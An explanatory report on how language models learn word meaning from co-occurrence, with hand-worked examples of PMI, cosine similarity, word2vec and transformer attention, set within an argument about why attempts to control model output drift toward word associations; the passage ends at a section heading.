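# Word co-occurrence, story understanding and the control of language model output

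## Words as vectors, and the argument to be tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know about language by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. This training makes them sensitive to which words tend to occur together. A person reading a story also seems to work out who did what, when and why. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how fundamental this difference is. The answer matters in practice because anyone who writes instructions for a model, edits its internal workings or trains it on chosen texts relies on some idea of how it processes words.

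### Tokens and prediction

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. In the book's example, "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. To produce text, the program picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process with the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77.

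The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens. Words in other languages often consist of several tokens. For example, the German title of one of Einstein's 1905 papers has 12 words and 27 tokens, three of them for *Trägheit* (inertia).

The model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts each token of a real text in turn. After each wrong prediction, the training procedure changes the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable next time. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and hears the correct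 answer after each mistake. The network is given no labels showing which words are nouns or which character did what.

### Vectors and cosine similarity

A network calculates with numbers, so each token has to become numbers first. A vector is a list of numbers, and an embedding is a vector that stands for a token. The simplest way to make one is to count neighbours. In the chapter on embeddings from an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) take a window of four words on either side of a target word and count what turns up in it. Some of their counts from Wikipedia:

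| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a vector. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For "cherry" and "strawberry", the dot product is 27,004 and the lengths are about 442.9 and 62.9, which gives a cosine of 0.97.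 The cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.02 for "cherry" and "digital".

The word "pie" appears near "cherry" seven times as often as it does near "strawberry", but the cosine of their two vectors is still close to 1. Cosine compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length, so a rare word can match a common one. The contrast is also starker here than in real use, because the textbook example uses hand-picked columns. A full vector of this kind has one column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and nearly all the entries are zero.

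Language models use shorter vectors with few zeros, and they learn the numbers during training instead of counting. Learned vectors can contain negative numbers, so their cosines can fall below zero, which never happens with raw counts. Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of* gives lengths of 4,096 numbers for Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 for OpenAI's GPT-3. Single entries rarely correspond to anything a person could name. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, told the magazine that the contents look like "a grab bag of stuff". A vector's position is informative only relative to other vectors. For example, the vector for "dog" is closer to the one for "cat" than to the one for "chair".

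### Static and contextual embeddings

"Mouse" can mean a rodent or a device for moving a cursor. A static embedding gives the word the same vector in every sentence, whichever meaning is intended. A large language model starts with static vectors and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the vector at every position, partly from vectors at other positions. The result is a contextual embedding, a vector for one occurrence of "mouse" in a particular text.

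Activations are the numbers inside the model at one layer and one token position while it processes a text. They change with every input, whereas the parameters are fixed after training. Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning* points out that in a model that reads from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. If a text begins "The mouse squeaked", the activations at "squeaked" can reflect the mouse, but those at "mouse" cannot reflect the squeak.

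Language models learn their input vectors during pretraining, together with the rest of the network. Alvarado (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know*, mistakenly describes them as starting from a ready-made table of static vectors such as GloVe, which Stanford researchers published in 2014. This error matters little for Alvarado's larger argument that everything in such a model derives from which words occur together.

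### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote that the small dog crossed the road. Both outputs could plausibly appear next to the prompt, the text that the user supplies, but neither answers it.

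Instruction tuning deals with this by training the base model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to predict the response from the instruction. University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, the same prompt, in which a person overwhelmed with work asks what to do. The base version continues the text because nothing in its training marks the prompt as one side of a conversation.

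Modern models usually go through two more stages. In preference alignment, training raises the probability of responses that people or other models preferred and lowers the probability of those they rejected. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, training rewards answers that a program can check and finds correct, for instance in mathematics. The public mostly uses models that have been through all of these stages, so an argument about what pretraining teaches does not necessarily apply to them.

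### The distributional hypothesis

In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) proposed that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference in their environments. He defined an environment as the other elements around a word, each in its particular position, and a word's distribution as the sum of all its environments. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same environments, apart from sentences that contrast the two words, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some. Computer scientists call this claim the distributional hypothesis, and usually state it as the idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings.

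They often quote the British linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, was discussing the word "ass", which keeps company with "you silly" and "don't be such an". He thought that such habitual company was one part of a word's meaning, and that a full account also had to describe the situation in which the word was used, including the people taking part, what they were doing, the objects around them and the effect of the words.

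Harris wanted to describe language without relying on meaning or history, which makes him and Firth an unlikely pair of founders for distributional semantics. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, read both closely and found two divergent theories. The field cites them as one theory but mainly uses the narrower of the two, in which words relate only to other words.

Versions of the hypothesis differ in strength. Jurafsky and Martin say that people can learn some aspects of meaning from text alone. Sahlgren (2008), in the *Italian Journal of Linguistics*, went further and argued that, under the assumptions of the distributional approach, representations built from distributions are complete accounts of linguistic meaning.

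### What "narrative grounding" means here

In this report, narrative grounding means tying words to a maintained representation of who did what, when and why. The word "grounding" also has other uses. Referential grounding means tying words to things in the world, for example through perception or action. Researchers who study conversation use "grounding" for the signals speakers use to show whether they have understood, such as asking "Which one?" when there are two boxes on the table.

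*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) uses the prompt "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favourite food is..." to measure the influence of irrelevant words. A reader understands that Henry's taste in animals has no bearing on what Michael eats, and expects pizza, curry or any other food that people eat. A pure word associator uses only the nearby words and the words that usually appear with them. Because "koalas" appears near "food" in the prompt, eucalyptus leaves become a more likely answer.

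A reader who had never heard of koalas could tell Henry and Michael apart, while a robot that could recognize a koala with its camera might still mix them up. Narrative and referential grounding can therefore each exist without the other, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. The example also covers only who likes what. It leaves out the order of events and their causes, which need longer texts.

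### The argument in five steps

The case that word association explains the trouble people have in controlling language models runs as follows.

1. Models learn from which tokens appear with which.
2. Learning of this kind yields word classes (sets of words that can fill the same slots, such as animals or months) and associations between words. It does not yield the course of events.
3. People understand a text through a model of the events it describes.
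4. People who write instructions for a machine assume that it reads as they do.
5. Attempts to control the machine therefore work through association, and they misfire in predictable ways.

The word "predictable" matters in the conclusion because every machine makes mistakes. According to step 5, the output will drift towards words that usually occur with those in the prompt, regardless of what the prompt as a whole means.

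All the steps except the third are open to serious dispute. Step 1 is a fair but loose description of pretraining, because a network that predicts the next token uses everything before it, in order, rather than counts of neighbouring words. Later training stages add information about which responses people preferred and which answers were correct. Developers also now train the most capable models on more than text, as *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) notes.

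Most of the disagreement is over step 2. In support of the argument, Alvarado holds that a system built on the distributional hypothesis has no place for reference and produces true sentences only by accident. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, separates "co-text", the surrounding words, from context, which includes the situation and the world people live in, and argues that language models have only co-text. Durt quotes and disputes the linguist Christopher Manning, who takes meaning to consist in a network of connections between linguistic forms and concludes that "there can be no doubt that pretrained language models learn meanings". Manning argues that someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, already has some of the word's meaning. Durt answers that the description helps only a person who understands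 the other words in it.

That exchange is mostly about reference, while step 2 is about events. Jurafsky and Martin report a finding more directly relevant to step 2. Researchers who examined the insides of language models found that the networks represent coreference, that is, which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. Telling Henry from Michael requires keeping track of this. Harris had also noticed that pronouns and other elements follow regular patterns across a whole discourse, so a learner with a long enough window might pick up some of what links one sentence to the next. It is a separate question whether that amounts to understanding the course of events.

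Step 3 relies on psychological research into situation models, the mental representations readers build as they follow a text. None of the writers above denies that people build them.

Step 4 is a claim about what people assume when they write for a machine, and the support for it is indirect. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by substituting simple text patterns. Users became so involved with it that some asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed. Durt similarly says that users of current models interpret the output so readily that the program appears to understand it. Both observations are about how people respond to what a machine writes, and a person moved by a chatbot's reply might still word instructions to it with great care.

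Step 5 draws on all the other steps, but it could be true even if step 2 is false. A model could represent Henry and Michael as separate people and still lean towards eucalyptus if the association is strong enough. Step 2 also does not guarantee step 5, because instruction tuning might suppress the misfires that a base model shows without giving the model any grasp of events.

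## How word classes are learned from neighbouring words

Step 2 of the argument is that learning from neighbouring words yields word classes but not the course of events. There is good support for the claim about word classes, since researchers using quite different methods over several decades have recovered classes such as nouns, verbs, animals and foods from neighbouring words alone. Some of these methods are simple enough to carry out on paper, so it is fairly easy to see what they capture and what they lose.

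### Occurring together and replacing each other

"Dog" and "barks" often occur together, a link that linguists call syntagmatic. The link between "dog" and "cat" is called paradigmatic because either word can replace the other in most sentences, such as "The dog slept on the sofa". A pair of words can have either link without the other. "Barks" cannot replace "dog" in the sentence about the sofa, and few sentences contain both "oculist" and "eye-doctor", although the two are interchangeable.

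Words belong to the same class when they can fill the same slots in a sentence. Redington, Chater and Finch (1998), in *Distributional Information*, quote a textbook test in which a word that can replace words of a known type is itself a word of that type. A linguist can ask a native speaker whether the sentence still sounds right after the swap. A computer program has only its corpus, and a small child has only the sentences it hears, but either can record each word's neighbours and compare the records. Two words with similar records probably belong to the same class, even if they have never appeared in the same sentence.

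### Twelve sentences worked by hand

Suppose that a whole language consisted of twelve two-word sentences, distributed like this:

| | sleeps | eats | breaks | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| glass | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| plate | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| total | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Raw counts exaggerate the importance of common words, which turn up near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

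PMI(w, c) = ln [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

"Cat" begins 3 of the 12 sentences and "sleeps" ends 3 of them, so random pairing would produce "cat sleeps" 12 × 3/12 × 3/12 = 0.75 times on average. It occurs twice, which is 2.67 times as often, so its PMI is the natural logarithm of 2.67, or 0.98. "Cat eats" also has an expected count of 0.75 but occurs only once, which gives a PMI of 0.29. "Glass breaks" occurs three times, but its PMI is only 0.69 because "breaks" is so common that random pairing would produce the sentence 1.5 times.

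"Cat breaks" never occurs, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to enter 0 instead. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, point out that this is slightly inconsistent. Two common words that occur together just once get a negative score, while two equally common words that never occur together get a 0, which is higher. Many researchers therefore use positive PMI, which turns every negative value into 0 as well. The twelve sentences contain no negative values, so here the two remedies give the same table:

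| | sleeps | eats | breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0 |
| dog | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0 |
| glass | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| plate | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The cosine of "cat" and "dog" is (0.98 × 0.29 + 0.29 × 0.98) / (0.98² + 0.29²) = 0.54. The cosine of "cat" and "glass" is 0, and the cosine of "glass" and "plate" is 1. "Cat" and "dog" are similar by this measure although no sentence contains both and nothing in the calculation refers to animals. Raw counts would give "cat" and "dog" a cosine of 0.80. The PMI figure is lower because PMI gives little weight to "cat eats" and "dog sleeps", which are barely more common than chance.

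This kind of table can lose information about who did what to whom. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three pairs: "dog" with "bites", "bites" with "man", and "dog" with "man". If the counts are symmetric, meaning that they ignore which word came first, the two sentences produce identical tables, and nothing computed from those tables can show who bit whom. Counting left and right neighbours separately fixes this for a single sentence. In a large corpus, however, the counts from all the sentences are added together. The totals show that "dog" comes before "bites" more often than "man" does, but they don't preserve what any individual sentence said, such as that a man bit a dog.

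### Merging words into classes

In 1992 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM published a way of turning such counts directly into classes. They wanted to improve n-gram models, the language models of the time, which predicted each word from the one or two before it by looking up how often that sequence had occurred. Most possible sequences never occur in even a very large corpus, so the models were constantly having to guess. Brown's group split the prediction into two parts:

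P(word | previous word) ≈ P(class | previous class) × P(word | class)

A model with a class for days of the week can give a sensible probability to "until Tuesday" even if its training text includes "until Monday" and "until Friday" but not "until Tuesday".

The program starts with each word in its own class and repeatedly merges two classes, each time choosing the pair whose merger loses the least mutual information between neighbouring classes. This mutual information is the PMI averaged over all the neighbouring pairs in the text, and in the twelve sentences it is 0.72. Merging "glass" with "plate" loses nothing, since the two words have the same neighbours. Merging "cat" with "dog" loses 0.03, and merging "cat" with "glass" loses 0.35. Among the nouns, the program would therefore group the tableware first, then the animals, and would avoid mixing the two groups. The method allows each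 word only one class, so it cannot separate the noun and verb uses of words such as "fish".

### Elman's network

A program can also learn word classes without explicitly counting anything, by trying to predict the next word. Elman (1990) tested this in *Finding Structure in Time* with 10,000 artificial sentences of two or three words, drawn from a vocabulary of 29. A generator filled templates such as human–eat–food and human–destroy–breakable thing with suitable words. Elman then joined the sentences into one unbroken stream of 27,354 words. Each word had an arbitrary code of 31 digits, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so the codes for "cat" and "dog" had no more in common than those for "cat" and "smash".

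The network received one word at a time and was trained to predict the next. It had 150 hidden units between its input and output, and their values correspond to what this report calls activations. At each step, the hidden units received the current word and a copy of their previous values, so earlier words could affect later predictions. Networks with this kind of loop are called recurrent. Training consisted of six passes through the stream of words.

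No network could have predicted every word correctly, because "woman smash" might continue with "plate" or "glass". Elman therefore compared the network's output with the actual frequencies of all the words that could come next, and the mean cosine between the two was 0.916. To see how the network made its predictions, he averaged the hidden values for each word over all its occurrences and grouped words with similar averages into a tree. The tree's main branches were verbs and nouns. Verbs were divided by whether they always, sometimes or never took an object. Nouns were divided into animate and inanimate, with animate nouns split into humans and animals, and inanimate nouns into groups that included food and breakable things.

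A smaller experiment in the same article helps explain why prediction should produce classes. Elman strung together the syllables "ba", "dii" and "guu" in random order and trained a network to predict the next letter. After seeing a consonant, the network could predict which vowel would follow and how many times. It could not predict which consonant would start the next syllable, but its output correctly indicated that the letter would be a consonant. A learner can often predict only the class of the next item, so a network that encodes classes makes smaller errors.

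Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging might have created the tree by itself. The hidden values depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same kinds of words, so their averages could be similar even in an untrained network. Elman then grouped all the individual occurrences without averaging. The tree had the same shape, and no occurrence of any word fell on another word's branch. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence were mostly grouped separately from those at the end. These hidden values are an early example of what researchers now call contextual embeddings.

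Elman also replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", throughout a new set of sentences and ran them through the trained network without further training. "Zog" took the same place in the tree as "man" had. The network had never processed the code for "zog" before, so the word's position could only reflect the words that preceded it.

The main weakness of the experiment is that Elman had built the classes into the templates, so the network recovered what was already there. Redington and colleagues describe a follow-up by Chater and Conkey, who replaced the averaged hidden values with counts of which words came directly after each word. Their tree was extremely close to the network's, so at least for sentences this simple, the network's classes were more or less a summary of those counts. Elman stressed that nothing in the network connected the category of animals to any actual animal, and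 his colleague Jay McClelland compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

### Real speech to children

Psychologists wanted to know whether the same method could work on the speech children hear. Steven Pinker had argued in 1984 that it could not, because a child who heard "John eats meat", "John eats slowly" and "the meat is good" might conclude that "the slowly is good" is English. Redington and colleagues thought this was a fair objection to a learner that generalises from single examples, but not to one that pools evidence from many.

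They tested this on 2.5 million words of adult speech, mostly recorded in North American homes with children present. For each of the 1,000 most common words, they counted how often each of the 150 most common words appeared in four positions: two places before, one before, one after and two after. Counting each position separately gave every word a vector of 600 numbers and preserved some information about word order. They then measured how similar the vectors were, using rank correlation instead of the cosine, and had a program group similar words into a tree. Cutting the tree at one level of similarity gave 37 groups, and the 12 largest contained 910 of the words.

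They compared the groups with a dictionary's word classes using two scores. Accuracy is the proportion of word pairs in the same group that also belong to the same class. Completeness is the proportion of word pairs in the same class that the program put in the same group. Chance means randomly assigning words to groups of the same sizes.

| Class | Words | Accuracy (chance) | Completeness (chance) |
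|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 407 | 0.90 (0.43) | 0.53 (0.14) |
| Verbs | 239 | 0.72 (0.25) | 0.24 (0.14) |
| Adjectives | 81 | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.45 (0.16) |
| Prepositions | 21 | 0.33 (0.03) | 0.53 (0.16) |
| Conjunctions | 9 | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.33 (0.24) |
| All classes | 956 | 0.72 (0.27) | 0.47 (0.17) |

Elsewhere the article gives overall figures of 0.79 and 0.45 for the same four positions. By either set of figures, the groups are far better than chance but still well short of perfect. The figures are also somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose by hand the level at which to cut the tree.

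Nouns are learned best because their neighbours are predictable. A small set of words such as "the" and "a" comes before most nouns, whereas conjunctions can have almost any word on either side. Some groups also reflected meaning. For example, words for food ended up close together among the nouns.

Further experiments showed that preceding words were more informative than following ones, and that words more than two places away contributed very little. When Redington and colleagues recorded only whether two words had ever occurred together, not how often, performance fell almost to chance. With 100,000 words of speech the groups were only slightly better than chance, but with a million, accuracy had already reached 0.72 and completeness 0.42. Children can easily hear that much speech. From an earlier measurement of how fast mothers talk, the researchers calculated that an hour of play a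 day exposes a child to about 1.5 million words a year.

*Frequent frames as a cue for grammatical categories in child directed speech* (Mintz, 2003) uses a stricter kind of context called a frame, which is a pair of words with exactly one word between them, such as "you __ it". In the speech to a child called Peter, nearly all the words in that frame were verbs, including "put" (52 times), "see" (28) and "do" (27). Mintz expected that requiring both neighbours would weed out accidental contexts. Pinker had worried that a child who heard "John ate fish", "John ate rabbits" and "John can fish" would go on to say "John can rabbits".

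Mintz analysed the adults' speech in recordings of six children, none older than two and a half, using the 45 most common frames for each child. Average accuracy was 0.98, against 0.46 by chance. When he counted pronouns separately from nouns, and auxiliaries and forms of "be" separately from other verbs, accuracy was 0.91, against 0.27 by chance. Completeness was only 0.07 with the broader classes and 0.12 with the narrower ones, against 0.03 by chance for both. Every frame creates its own group, so each child's data gave several separate groups of verbs. The groups were generally fairly large and almost pure, but a learner would still have to work out which ones belonged together. The frames contained only about 6% of the words spoken, but the different words found in them made up half of everything the adults said.

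Both studies measure the information available in speech, but neither shows that children use it. As evidence that children do, Mintz cites laboratory work in which 18-month-olds picked up links between words that were not next to each other, and adults sorted invented words by the frames around them.

### word2vec

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, a program that learns static embeddings from ordinary text. It was very popular for several years, until large language models replaced it for most purposes. It is still useful to mathematicians because it is small enough to analyse. The most common version works as follows.

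1. Give every word two vectors of random numbers, one for when it is the target word and one for when it is a neighbour.
2. Take a target word from the text and a word from the window around it. Calculate the dot product, x, of the target's target vector and the neighbour's neighbour vector. Convert it into a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and treat the result as the probability that the pair came from real text.
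3. Make k false pairs by combining the same target with words drawn at random, common words more often than rare ones. Calculate the same probability for each.
4. Change the vectors slightly to raise the probability for the real pair and lower it for the false ones.
5. Repeat this for the whole corpus, typically billions of words. Then keep the target vectors and discard the neighbour vectors.

The intuition is that "cat" and "dog" end up with similar target vectors because training pulls both towards the neighbour vectors of words such as "sleeps" and "eats". Levy and Goldberg say they knew of no formal proof of this.

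In 2014 they did prove something about the dot products. Write #(w, c) for the number of times words w and c occur as a real pair, #(w) and #(c) for the number of pairs containing each of them, and |D| for the total number of real pairs. Over the whole corpus, random drawing produces the false pair (w, c) about k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| times. Real pairs push x up and false pairs push it down. Training settles where the two pushes balance:

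#(w, c) × σ(−x) = k × [ #(w) × #(c) / |D| ] × σ(x)

Dividing σ(x) by σ(−x) gives eˣ, so

x = ln [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − ln k = PMI(w, c) − ln k

For "cat sleeps" in the twelve sentences, the best dot product is 0.98 with one false pair per real pair, and 0.98 − ln 5 = −0.63 with five. Word2vec never calculates PMI, but training moves its dot products towards a table of PMI values, each reduced by the same amount. Writing a large table as the product of two smaller ones is called factorisation, and Levy and Goldberg call word2vec's factorisation implicit because the program never builds the large table.

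The proof assumes that the vectors are long enough for every dot product to reach its own best value. Vectors used in practice are much too short. In Levy and Goldberg's experiment on Wikipedia, the vocabulary of 189,533 words made about 36 billion possible pairs, but vectors of 1,000 numbers gave the program only about 380 million numbers to adjust. The program can therefore only approximate the best values, with errors on frequent pairs counting more than errors on rare ones. The 2014 result does not establish which approximation it reaches.

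### Which patterns the vectors keep

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered the question for a slightly simplified word2vec. They replaced its training objective with a close approximation, chose convenient weights for the word pairs and gave each word a single vector for both roles. The vectors then approximate a table called M*. With equal weights for real and random pairs, its entry for words i and j is

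M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [ ½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) ]

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of the two words occurring together, and PᵢPⱼ is the probability expected by chance. The entry is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance. For a pair that occurs 2.67 times as often as that, the entry is 0.91, close to the PMI of 0.98. The two measures differ most for pairs that never occur together, where the entry is −2 and the PMI is minus infinity.

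A symmetric table like M* is a sum of simple patterns called eigenmodes. Each eigenmode consists of an eigenvector v, which assigns one number to every word, and an eigenvalue λ, which gives the strength of the pattern. Karkada and colleagues proved that a model whose vectors have d numbers keeps the d patterns with the highest eigenvalues and drops all the others, provided that those d eigenvalues are not negative. The vector for word i is

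( √λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i) )

apart from a possible rotation of the whole set, which leaves every cosine unchanged. When training starts from very small numbers, the model learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first.

For the twelve sentences, with all seven words as both rows and columns, only two patterns have positive eigenvalues. The stronger one (5.3) separates "cat", "dog", "sleeps" and "eats" from "glass", "plate" and "breaks". The weaker one (0.46) separates "cat" and "sleeps" from "dog" and "eats". A model limited to one number per word would therefore distinguish animals from tableware but not "cat" from "dog".

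The example also gives "cat" and "sleeps" exactly the same vector, which is undesirable. With a single vector for both roles, a high dot product means that two words occur together, so the model groups words by topic and mixes nouns with verbs. The earlier calculation avoided this by comparing nouns only with other nouns, using the verbs that followed them. The contrast is less sharp in real text, which has longer sentences and a larger vocabulary, but the strongest patterns are still topics. Karkada and colleagues trained their model on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 numbers per vector. The words closest to the first pattern were people's names, which are typical of biographies. Those closest to the second concerned government, and those closest to the third concerned geography. By the hundredth pattern, there was no recognizable theme.

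To check that the simplified model resembled the original, they compared several methods on a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" The program finds the answer by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adding the vector for "woman" and looking for the word whose vector is nearest the result. The same arithmetic also reveals gender associations unrelated to royalty.

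| Method | Analogies correct |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified model | 65.1% |
| Direct factorisation of M* | 66.3% |
| Direct factorisation of positive PMI | 50.6% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% |

PMI does so badly here because it takes extreme values for pairs that rarely occur. A direct factorisation mostly fits these values, and fits the pairs that carry meaning less well. M* caps the extreme values, and factorising it almost matches word2vec without any training. This is good evidence that word2vec's vectors contain little beyond co-occurrence statistics, although the proof covers only the simplified version and the experiments were small by current standards.

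Other researchers have extended this approach. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives the analogies themselves from the ratio inside the PMI formula. In its model, each word is a combination of yes-or-no attributes, and the analogies are nearly perfect only if every attribute has a small, similar effect on co-occurrence and the vectors are short. Two papers from 2026, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, use the same mathematics to explain circles and hierarchies among word vectors.

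A large language model predicts the next token from everything before it, so results about word2vec may not apply to it. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) connects the two in part through a simplified mathematical model of next-token training, in which concepts again emerge as the main patterns in the statistics of the training data. But they may emerge in a different order than in word2vec. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) followed recurrent language models through training and found that they learned parts of speech before topics. Word order is a likely reason. After "the", a model can rule out most verbs without knowing what the text is about, whereas the counts behind M* ignore which word came first.

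## How context changes a word's vector, and how much co-occurrence explains

Unlike word2vec, a large language model can give the word "bank" different vectors in "river bank" and "savings bank". The calculation can take account of word order and combinations of several words, so it can do much more than count which pairs of words occur together. It is harder to establish how far trained models use this ability.

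### One word through a transformer

Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, a design that a team at Google published in 2017. Given the texts "the river bank" and "the savings bank", the model first looks up a stored vector for each token. For simplicity, suppose that each vector has only two numbers, one for water and one for money, and that "bank" starts as (1, 1). As Grindrod explains in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2026), the model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Many newer models instead encode position slightly later, by rotating the queries and keys described below. The example leaves position out for now.

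The next step is attention, in which each position collects information from other positions. The model multiplies the vector at every position by three tables of learned numbers, which produces three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. The query at one position and the key at another determine how much the first draws on the second, and the value is what it draws. For position j, the weight on position i is

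wᵢ = exp(qⱼ · kᵢ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qⱼ · kₘ / √d)

Here q is a query, k is a key, d is the number of entries in each, and m runs over every position from the start of the text to j. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. The model then adds the weighted values to the vector it already had:

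new xⱼ = xⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

In "the river bank", suppose the query at "bank" gives scores of 0 for "the", 2 for "river" and 1 for "bank" itself. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the value for "river" is (2, 0) and the other two values are (0, 0), attention adds (1.33, 0) to the vector for "bank", which changes from (1, 1) to (2.33, 1). If "savings" replaces "river", with the same scores but a value of (0, 2), the vector becomes (1, 2.33) instead. The two vectors for "bank" were identical at the start and now have a cosine similarity of 0.72.

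A real layer does this many times in parallel, each time with a different set of learned tables, called an attention head. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, and each head works with short vectors of 128 numbers. Another learned table combines the heads' results. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large table, suppresses the negative results, multiplies by a second table and adds the outcome to the original vector. The suppression step means the network can respond to a combination, such as "bank" together with water, in a way that it doesn't respond to either part alone. The next layer repeats all these steps with its own tables.

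After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the vector at the final position with the output vector of each token in the vocabulary. The same exponential formula turns these dot products into probabilities for the next token. A word such as "flooded" should be more probable after "the river bank" than after "the savings bank", and the reverse should hold for a word such as "account".

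Grindrod connects this to a dispute in the philosophy of language about how much of a word's meaning is fixed. If a plant's brown leaves are painted green, calling them green may be true in one context and false in another. Contextualists conclude that context can change what any expression contributes to a sentence's meaning. Grindrod finds that transformers partly fit this view, since attention can change any word's vector in whatever way training favours. But every word also starts with a fixed vector of the same form as its final one, and this starting vector resembles the stable meaning that the contextualists' opponents defend. The comparison assumes that the final vectors are interpretations of the words, which sceptics such as Durt would not accept.

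### Where word order enters

A sum is the same in any order, so without position information the first layer would make the same change to the full stop's vector in "Dog bites man." and "Man bites dog." Adding position vectors prevents this by giving "dog" a different vector, and so a different key and value, in first place than in third. Reading from left to right also gives some information about order, because "dog" can draw only on itself in the first sentence but also on "man" and "bites" in the second.

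Attention also differs from pair counting in that its weights must add up to 1, so the influence of "river" on "bank" depends on which other words are present. From the second layer onwards, the model also compares vectors that already reflect the surrounding words, so it can respond to particular combinations of three or more words.

A transformer can also use a word pairing that occurs only in its current input, which co-occurrence counts from the training text could not predict. Suppose a story introduces an invented character called Zorbel Quimp. When "Zorbel" appears again, attention heads known as induction heads find what followed it the first time and raise the probability of "Quimp".

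### How far the vectors move

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, measured how much a word's vector changes between sentences. They drew 1,200 words at random from a dictionary database and had the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sets of sentences containing each one. Then they calculated the angle between the word's final-layer vector in the first sentence of a set and its vector in the others.

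| Change to the first sentence | Llama 3 | Llama 2 | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for an earlier word | 15° | 15° | 15° | 17° |
| Antonym for an earlier word | 23° | 22° | 23° | 25° |
| Negation before the word | 30° | 29° | 29° | 32° |
| Paraphrase | 39° | 41° | 37° | 43° |
| Different sense of the word | 56° | 60° | 59° | 64° |

The models separate different senses of a word, but a paraphrase that keeps the sense still moves the word's vector about two thirds as far as a change of sense does. A contextual embedding therefore captures more than the word's dictionary sense. One likely reason is that the model uses the final-layer vector to predict the next token, and a paraphrase can change what is likely to come next.

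### The circle of months

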